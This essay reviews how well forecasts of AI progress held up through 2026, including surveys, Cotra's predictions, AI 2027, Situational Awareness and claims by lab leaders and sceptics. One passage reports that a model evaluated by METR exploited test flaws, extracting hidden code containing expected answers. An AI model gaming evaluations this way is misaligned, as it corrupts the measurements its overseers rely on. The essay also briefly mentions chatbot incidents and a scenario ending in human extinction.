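AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey in January 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", or how much AI speeds up its users' work. One question asks for the doubling time of the METR time horizon as of December 31, 2026. Traders in a Manifold prediction market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, gave a 36% chance to a doubling time under 3.5 months, 17% to 3.5 to 4 months and the rest to a longer one. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The survey specifies its own calculation, so its final figure may differ.

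Cotra published a separate set of forecasts on January 14, 2026. For numbers with an existing trend she gave these medians:

| Quantity | Value in January | Median for the end of 2026 | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% METR time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | Not stated |
| Annualized revenue of the same three companies | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion |

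None of the three forecasts has resolved. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on 37 benchmarks into one number, had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra was predicting that the trend would continue. She describes her revenue forecast of $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion, and five times would be about $150 billion.

These forecasts were probably too low on mathematics. Cotra estimates that an index value of 169 corresponds to about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems. The same value would imply a lower score on Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch AI added in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on a revised version of Tier 4.

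In January 2026, Cotra forecast that METR's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. It had doubled a little less than twice a year over 2019 to 2025, a trend that would have put it somewhat under 20 hours, but she went higher because recent growth might have been faster. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who by then worked at METR, called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also found that AI coding agents had improved faster than its staff had expected.

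In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours at 50% success on new, harder tasks. Measured in doublings from January, the 24-hour forecast has a ratio of 0.93, and Cotra's March guess of 100 hours looks much too high. The comparison isn't clean, because her guess was about tasks like those in the older suite, which had no task longer than 30 hours and can't be used to measure 100 hours. But she had good reason to distrust the result that changed her mind, because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as she noted. The respondents who answered just after o3 also moved too far in response to one impressive model.

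### Cotra's ten tasks

Cotra's January post also named ten things that AI might be able to do by the end of 2026. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and the five harder ones about a 20% chance. She published her verdicts in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), having reached them with a lot of help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

| Field | About 80% likely | Verdict in August | About 20% likely | Verdict in August |
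|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film of festival quality | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
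| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

Cotra's overall impression was that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, slightly ahead in game play and game design, and roughly on schedule in logistics and video.

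The number of completed tasks weakly supports this. Her probabilities imply that about five of the ten tasks, four easy and one hard, would be done by the end of the year. By August 13, 60% of the forecast period had passed, so at an even pace three should have been done. Four were done if the visual novel and the mathematics paper count, which is a third more than expected. Those two cases are doubtful, and without them only two tasks were done and progress looks slower than she predicted.

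The forecast about a mathematics paper is doubtful because of its wording. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified them. When Cotra posted about this, several people replied that the agents still couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. She decided that AI had met the forecast in spirit, since she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. The forecast about a birthday party is doubtful because Cotra knew of no public example of AI organising one. AI may well be able to do it, but few people would pay for the computing and setup needed to prove it.

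She also points out that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI does better on tasks like that. The fields that lagged support her point. Planning a wedding, for example, means dealing with caterers, photographers and guests over several months. Companies have an obvious incentive to sell an AI that can do this, so she would expect to have heard if one had managed the whole job.

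In the same January post, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI could take over nearly all AI research and development by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. That forecast is still open.

### The expert panel's forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. This group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is broader than the safety community. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it answered two questions about the 80% METR time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

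| Group | Longest 80% METR time horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. With more than seven months of the year left, this was above the public's median forecast and less than half an hour below the medians of the experts and superforecasters. The forecasts are for the longest value achieved, which can't fall, so those two medians can be too high by less than half an hour, but there is no limit on how far they can be too low.

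The experts' median implies a doubling about every seven months, which is close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025 but slower than the pace since 2024. A doubling every four months would have raised the figure from 1.5 hours to about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The experts expected growth to slow sharply after that. Even at one doubling every seven months, the figure would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, but their median forecast for reaching 8 hours was 2030.

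METR's changes to its tasks make the final grade hard to predict. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not get a firm result, because the estimate depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the tests. The model exploited such flaws more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

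The 27 hours in that update is for 50% success, and two simple ways of estimating the 80% value disagree. In April the records were about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%. The same eight-to-one ratio would turn 27 hours into about 3.4 hours, which matches the experts' median. But if the 80% value of 3 hours 6 minutes measured in May doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of December, and the experts would have predicted little more than a third of the growth.

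The eight-to-one ratio is uncertain. METR estimates the 80% value by fitting a curve that relates a model's success rate to the length of the task. METR (2026) found in March that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% values of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% values by up to 100%. With another of these curves, the May result could have been as high as 6 hours, almost double the experts' forecast.

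The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, each doubling is nearly equally hard, so counting doublings is a fair way to score the 2026 forecasts.

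In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that we can learn little about ordinary work from these measurements. He compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. For the same models, estimates of the 80% METR time horizon were 33 times as long as the equivalent figure inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had not measured these time horizons itself, so Naam uses estimates that others derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those estimates put the record at 26.7 hours on September 1, far above either of the rough figures for the end of the year. The size of the gap is therefore doubtful, but METR's own results also show a difference between tasks with checkable answers and work that requires judgement. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's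 staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

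## AI 2027 and other scenarios from the safety community

A scenario is a single story in which each development leads to the next, whereas survey respondents answer each question separately and their answers may not fit together. The safety community's best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen published in April 2025 with Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. The company automates coding in early 2027 and within about a year has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

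### One path and the authors' medians

Neither of AI 2027's two lead forecasters, Kokotajlo and Lifland, thought AGI was more likely than not by the end of 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives their median dates for AGI when the scenario was published as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", the stage at which AI can do all of a company's coding, was 2030. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as the most likely single year or close to it. One of the scenario's authors, commenting on *My AI predictions for 2027*, placed it at roughly their 80th percentile for speed, meaning about a one-in-five chance of faster progress.

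The dates in AI 2027 are early partly because the story took so long to write. When Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median was 2027. By publication his median was later, but moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the text.

A scenario can also run too fast because its writers pick the most likely duration for each step. Suppose a scenario has four consecutive steps, and each has a 50% chance of taking three months, a 30% chance of taking six and a 20% chance of taking twelve. Picking the most likely duration each time gives a total of twelve months. The average total is almost 23 months, and the chance of finishing in twelve is one in sixteen. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) pointed out that a step can't be much quicker than three months but can easily be much slower.

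Lifland replied that the team had not strictly picked the most likely option at each point, because doing so produces a world with too few surprises. A story written that way would never include an upheaval with a 3% chance of happening in any month, even though it has about a 52% chance of happening within two years. He thinks they probably should have included more such events.

A world that moves more slowly than *AI 2027* may therefore be just what its authors expected. Several newspapers missed this distinction when they reported on the authors' newer forecasting model. The AI Futures Project points out that the newspapers compared the scenario's date, which was a most likely year, with the date the new model gave with every input set to its median. The newspapers also presented the result as Kokotajlo's view, although the inputs were Lifland's estimates.

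### How the pace multiplier works

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 using their pace multiplier, which compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario.

The predictions about company value make a simple example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, about two and a half months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months:

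pace = time in the scenario ÷ time in reality = 2.5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.42

The authors' own estimate of the pace for valuation was 0.44. When a prediction has a date but the real value has not yet reached the predicted one, a grader can instead divide the actual gain by the predicted gain. AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score, by the authors' count, was 74.5%, so the gain was 2.5 points instead of 13, a pace of 0.19.

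Across all categories, quantitative progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which corresponds to a forecast ratio of about 1.5.

| Category | In the scenario | In reality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Behind |
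| 80% METR time horizon | Two different curves | | 0.66 or 1.04 |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | A steady rise | About the level assumed for the start | Far behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace |

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so averaging the predictions individually gives a higher figure than averaging the categories. The authors prefer the lower figure because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. The result for computing power also depends partly on their guess that no company had completed a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Companies no longer publish enough to confirm this.

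### A wrong starting point and a wrong graph

AI 2027's prediction for research speed-up looks less accurate than it should. Its multiplier was only 0.17, mainly because the estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research was later lowered. As an invented example, suppose AI 2027 estimated that AI made research 1.2 times as fast in April 2025 and predicted 1.5 times by early 2026, but the revised figures are 1.0 and 1.25. Measured from the original starting point, the gain is 0.05 instead of the predicted 0.30, a pace of 0.17. Measured from the corrected starting point, the gain is 0.25 and the pace is 0.83. AI 2027 overestimated how useful AI was, but it was much closer on how quickly AI was improving.

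One reason for the correction was a randomised trial by METR, in which experienced open-source programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. By contrast, the median estimate among Anthropic's technical staff was that AI doubled their coding speed. Unlike a company's revenue, the true effect of AI on coding speed can't be looked up.

Progress on the 80% METR time horizon ran at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on what *AI 2027* is taken to have predicted. The first figure compares progress with a typical path from the forecasting model, among those in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027. The second compares it with the graph shared when *AI 2027* came out, which contained an error and showed a steeper curve.

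Both numbers are correct, but a study of the community's public forecasts should use 0.66, because it measures the forecast that the public saw. Anyone who planned around the published graph would have expected about 50% more progress than occurred. The pace of 1.04 is the better test of the model.

Early results that match the model's path are also weak support for the scenario, because the path gets steeper over time. It reaches an 80% METR time horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. The higher of the two rough projections from METR's results reaches about 14 hours by then. The gap is about three doublings, or eleven months of progress at the doubling time METR reported in November.

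### What 65% says about the medians

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, coding automation would arrive in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 for AGI lies between the two, so he expected roughly this pace.

Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace was faster than Lifland expected. AI 2027 reaches coding automation about 21 months after publication. Lifland's median was the middle of 2030, about 62 months after publication, which implied an average pace of only about 34% of the scenario's. The 65% grade therefore means that the scenario was too fast, Kokotajlo's median was about right and Lifland's was too late.

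This calculation assumes a constant pace, which neither author expects. They think growth in computing power and research staff will slow, which would move coding automation to mid-2028 and superintelligence to mid-2030. Even the adjusted date for coding is about two years before Lifland's median. Neither man drew that conclusion in 2025, when both moved their dates later.

### The August regrading

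In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027 again and found that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined. Kokotajlo used 75% as a central figure. The February and August grades cover different questions, so the change between them does not show that AI progress sped up.

The August grading dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-Bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It also had separate estimates of research speed-up for public and internal AI systems, while the February grading had only one. Dropping predictions can change the average pace even when actual progress is the same. For example, if five hypothetical categories had paces of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.05, their average would be 0.65, and removing the slowest would raise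 it to 0.76.

Some of the rise was real, because by spring 2026 the leading companies' valuations had caught up with the scenario and their revenue was further ahead of it. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion of annualized revenue in 2026. Anthropic had about $81 billion by October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). To separate the real part of the rise from the effect of the change in method, someone would have to grade the same list of predictions twice under the same rules.

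Research speed-up was still well behind the scenario, and estimates of it varied more than before. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in coding speed. A newer METR study estimated the increase at between 4% and 20%, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo estimated a doubling. In the scenario, AI research as a whole goes 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and a grader could call that prediction nearly right or badly wrong depending on which of these sources they trust.

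The largest numerical miss in August was on how much attention the public pays to AI. The survey the authors had chosen to measure this showed no increase. They think AI is much more prominent than a year earlier, though, and wonder whether they chose the wrong survey.

### Predictions without numbers

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions were on pace. Agents that could shop or fill in spreadsheets appeared in mid-2025 and struggled to find users, while coding agents spread quickly. Some of the correct predictions were easy to make. For example, Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that the passage on how companies train models to follow a written list of rules was already true when the scenario came out.

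They also listed several misses. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead, but they estimated the real lead at zero to two months. The scenario also predicted no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die, except ones that users deliberately provoked. They left open whether that prediction had failed after xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, partly at users' prompting.

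In the August review, the section for early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well, but the next section, "China Wakes Up", did not. In that section, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for computing power, and the review found no sign of either. AI 2027 was about right that Chinese models would be six months behind the best American ones, since a comparison of scores suggested a gap of seven months.

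### Did outsiders grade *AI 2027* differently?

The most detailed outside review of AI 2027's first few months was more generous than the authors were. In October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that the scenario's predictions for August had come true in September, weeks late. The opposite happened with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who gave his own predictions far higher marks than outsiders did.

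The difference comes mainly from which scores were counted. The reviewer used Claude Sonnet 4.5's 82% on SWE-Bench Verified, which Anthropic's model achieved by running many attempts in parallel and choosing among the answers. The authors used single-attempt scores, on which the best model had reached only 81% by the end of the year. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the scenario predicted 65%, and the reviewer found scores of 62% at the end of September and 70% in early October. Those scores came from the revised version of the test, while the prediction was about the original.

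The scenario was too fast even on the reviewer's figures. Its predictions reached only about five months ahead, so a one-month delay means progress ran at 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, of the predicted pace. Using the same parallel-attempt scores, a commenter found a gain of 12 points in six months where the scenario implied 15 in five, which is 0.67 of the predicted pace. "A month late" and "a third slower" describe nearly the same evidence, though the first sounds much more favorable to the scenario.

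Another commenter questioned the value of the test, since the predictions for mid-2025 were not considered radical and even a firm sceptic of the scenario would probably not have expected a much larger error. *AI 2027* differs from more cautious forecasts mainly in what it predicts will happen after AI automates coding, which no one has yet been able to check.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario had a much longer forecast horizon. He published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, with a section for each year from 2022 to 2026. His median date for AGI at the time was 2029, so the story, which ends in 2026, contains no sudden leap to superhuman AI.

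Jonny Spicer graded the predictions for the first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), giving two points for a correct prediction and one for a partly correct or ambiguous one. Spicer's summary slightly undercounts the partly correct and ambiguous predictions, so the totals here come from the yearly figures.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Average score out of 2 |
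|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. With so few predictions, chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in nine. Still, we would expect accuracy to decline in a story where each year builds on the one before.

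One of the best predictions was that by 2023 the revenue from a large model would repay its training cost within about a year. Another was the size of the largest training run in 2024. One of the worst was that by 2024 chatbots would have attracted most of the users they would ever get. Kokotajlo also expected many new factories to relieve the chip shortage in 2024, but only seven opened between 2022 and 2024, and none could make the most advanced chips.

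Spicer used the scoring method that the research firm Arb had applied to science-fiction writers. Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 under that method, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average. Spicer spent only about an hour on the verdicts and relied mostly on intuition. The grading is also less independent than it looks, because Spicer changed several verdicts after showing them to Lifland, who by then was working with Kokotajlo.

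Kokotajlo reviewed his essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He was pleased to have foreseen the path from text predictors to chatbots, to models that write notes to themselves before answering, and to groups of agents that check one another's work. He agreed that he had been wrong about chip factories. He had also expected developers to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used mathematics, coding and web research.

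His largest miss was on politics, where the essay predicts a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate systems for liberals and conservatives. Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed this", though he later suggested that the effect of propaganda might be as large as he had predicted but hard to see. This is the only point in the interview where he seems to leave himself a way to claim he was right.

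Kokotajlo's self-assessment agrees well with Spicer's outside grading. Spicer judged the technical predictions better than the social ones and thought that the essay, if anything, underestimated AI's abilities. Kokotajlo said that he had underestimated how widely people would use AI. He had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and the real number is over a billion. But the essay expected changes in factories and propaganda to come sooner than they did.

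Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" has an impressive five-year record, but people chose to grade it after it had begun to look right. Other scenarios from 2021 may have failed without anyone checking them. Kokotajlo said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024, is part scenario and part argument for government action. It called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicted that the United States and China would race for it. Two years later, an outside scorecard graded eight of its main claims.

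| Claim | Verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track |
| Investment grows towards a trillion dollars | On track, and faster than predicted |
| Open models fade and secret algorithms give the US a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
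| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| AI rapidly improves itself between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Whether Aschenbrenner was wrong about open models depends on how we interpret his claim. The very best models are still closed, as he expected. But the scorecard put the leading Chinese open models only three to six months behind, and his policy advice assumes that a country can keep its lead by guarding its secrets. The scorecard marked the claim wrong on this broader interpretation. I think that is fair to the essay's argument, but the verdict is less clear-cut than it would be for a missed number.

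Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was more clearly wrong. He projected annualized AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, but in March 2026 another outside review put the most generous estimate at $60 billion. Anthropic alone had reached $81 billion by the end of October, EconoTimes reports, so the forecast was probably too early by months rather than years. Aschenbrenner overestimated revenue, while respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated it. He also underestimated investment, so averaging his two errors would make the essay look nearly unbiased.

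Both 2026 reviews relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude to collect evidence, and readers disputed some of the verdicts. A June 2025 audit checked growth in computing power and progress in algorithms separately. It found his overall rate roughly right, though individual models were above or below the trend by up to a factor of about three.

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both wrongly expected China's government to treat AGI as an urgent national project. By mid-2026, neither reviewers of *Situational Awareness* nor the AI Futures Project had found clear evidence that it was doing so. Even so, Chinese companies had stayed within months of the American leaders.

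## Dated claims by lab leaders and academic sceptics

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner explained their forecasts in enough detail for others to examine their reasoning. The heads of AI companies and many of their critics usually make predictions in a sentence or two of an interview. Far more people hear these remarks than read any survey or scenario, and each side in the dispute over AI hype likes to quote the other's worst ones.

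### Which claims count

The same rule applies to both groups so that the comparison is fair. A claim counts if a named person made it on a known date, an outsider could check it, and its deadline had passed by the start of December 2026.

Many well-known statements fail this test. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said AI was writing all of his code. He expected most of the industry to see similar figures "in the coming months", according to Fortune (2026), but he gave no deadline. Marcus's 2022 slogan that deep learning was "hitting a wall" has no deadline either.

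Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who was then also Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were soon answering such questions correctly. But a claim that something will never happen has no deadline, so events can only prove it wrong. In January 2025, LeCun forecast that the current type of language model had three to five years left, which can't be checked before 2028.

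A claim also has to wait for its deadline if events have already settled it. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that can work out new insights, and AI has since solved open problems in mathematics. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, lists a forecast that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's service looks very much like the kind he described. Counting such claims now would over-represent those that resolve early, the distortion that Lehmann found on Metaculus.

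### Amodei and 90% of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview that AI would be writing 90% of code "in three to six months", which meant by September 2025. He added that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all code, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and decide on the overall design.

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. The Information and ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* both took him to mean all code. After six months, the ITPro article compared his claim with figures from large software companies. Google had said in November 2024 that AI generated more than 25% of its code, and Microsoft had said in April 2025 that AI generated 20% to 30% of its own. Both figures predate September 2025, but later evidence was no closer to 90%. According to Fortune,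 a study published in *Science* in January 2026 found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers put on GitHub, and less in other countries. If Amodei meant all code, he was clearly wrong at the deadline.

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research checked Amodei's forecast in October 2025. Its *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* uses a more charitable reading of the forecast and considers only Anthropic's own code. By then Amodei had said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he replied that it was true of many teams, but not uniformly.

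Redwood estimated the share at about 50% of lines merged into a shared code base, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Including single-use scripts would bring the company-wide share closer to 90% than to 50%, but most people wouldn't count those.

The share of Anthropic's code written by AI then kept rising. A spokesperson told Fortune in January 2026 that it was between 70% and 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it at over 80% of merged lines in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could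 be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes.

If the May and September figures are comparable, Anthropic passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei's forecast, or 8 to 12 months late. It may have passed 90% slightly sooner, because the May figure understates Claude's share. Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's lines, and the lines not credited to Claude include code that other software generates automatically. If Claude wrote 85% of the lines, other software generated 6% and people wrote 9%, Claude's share excluding the automatically generated code would be 85 ÷ 94, or about 90%.

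Anthropic's figures on the volume of code provide a rough check. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. In the third quarter, average daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. AI wrote very little of the code in 2024, so if engineers now type no more by hand than they did then,

AI's share = 1 − (1 ÷ growth in code per engineer)

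This gives at least 87.5% for the spring and about 98% for the summer, which is consistent with passing 90% in mid-2026. It also suggests that AI was writing essentially all of Anthropic's code by September 2026, about six months later than Amodei had said it might.

Redwood expected the 90% claim to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. It probably came true near the end of that range or later, so even this sceptical review was slightly too optimistic about merged code.

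The delay for all code is harder to estimate because companies count differently. Google reported over 25% in November 2024, when Anthropic's figure was in the low single digits. Anthropic's engineers are unlikely to have used AI much less than Google's, so the two companies were probably measuring different things.

Growth in GitHub commits, or saved sets of changes, is also weak evidence that AI had reached 90% of code by volume. Anthropic reports that programmers and their tools made about one billion commits on the site in 2025, or 19 million a week. By mid-2026 the rate was 275 million a week. If people kept making commits at the 2025 rate, 93% of the mid-2026 commits were additional, and coding agents are the obvious source. But a commit can contain one line or thousands, and simple automated scripts make commits too.

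| Code counted | When AI reached 90% | Delay after September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Perhaps late 2025 | 0 to 3 months |
| Anthropic, merged lines | May to September 2026 | 8 to 12 months |
| All code, inferred from GitHub commits | Perhaps mid-2026 | About 9 months |
| All code, measured directly | No evidence of 90% yet | Unknown |

Redwood suggests reading "three to six months" as a roughly 65% chance that the forecast comes true by the end of the sixth month, so this miss alone is weak evidence that Amodei exaggerates. Redwood was more troubled that Amodei said the forecast had come true when it hadn't. Kurzweil also graded his own predictions generously, but Amodei runs a company that benefits when people believe AI is advancing quickly.

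Even a correct forecast of AI's share of code would be a poor guide to productivity. Redwood guessed that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would work less than twice as fast, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. In March 2026, 130 of Anthropic's research staff gave a median estimate that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Both estimates are far below the tenfold gain that readers might infer from AI writing 90% of the code.

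### Fourteen claims

The table applies the rule to seven claims from AI companies and seven from sceptics. A positive error means the speaker expected too much progress. Geoffrey Hinton was both an academic and a part-time researcher at Google when he made his claim.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI companies* | | | | |
| Hinton, November 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021 | Only on some narrow tasks | Positive, size unclear |
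| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Tesla will have over a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Missed | +5.5 years or more |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI will "probably" be smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Missed | Positive, size depends on definition |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Mainly in coding | About 0 for coding, positive elsewhere |
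| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of the code | September 2025 | Missed | +8 to 12 months at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all of the code | March 2026 | Missed | About +6 months at Anthropic |
| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI will have an automated research intern | September 2026 | Met | 0 |
| *Sceptics* | | | | |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Chatbots that remember long-term context will be in use | 2025 | Met between 2022 and 2024 | −1 to −3 years |
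| Brooks, January 2018 | No agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning before 2023 | Start of 2023 | Correct | None |
| Brooks, January 2018 | No driverless taxis in ten major US cities before 2025 | Start of 2025 | Correct | None |
| Marcus, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | End of 2025 | Correct | None |
| Marcus, January 2025 | Agents will be unreliable except in very narrow uses | End of 2025 | Mostly correct | Negative for coding |
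| Marcus, January 2025 | AI will replace less than 10% of the workforce | End of 2025 | Correct | None |
| Marcus, January 2025 | AI companies' valuations "could well" start to fall | End of 2025 | Wrong | Negative |

Altman's October 2025 goal of having an AI research intern in 2026 is the clearest success for a lab. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports his announcement, which also set a goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on September 6, 2026 that it had reached the intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

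That definition is modest and allows for human direction, which the system still needs. In OpenAI's data for the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. METR's later result of up to 27 hours at 50% success makes OpenAI's claim about task length believable.

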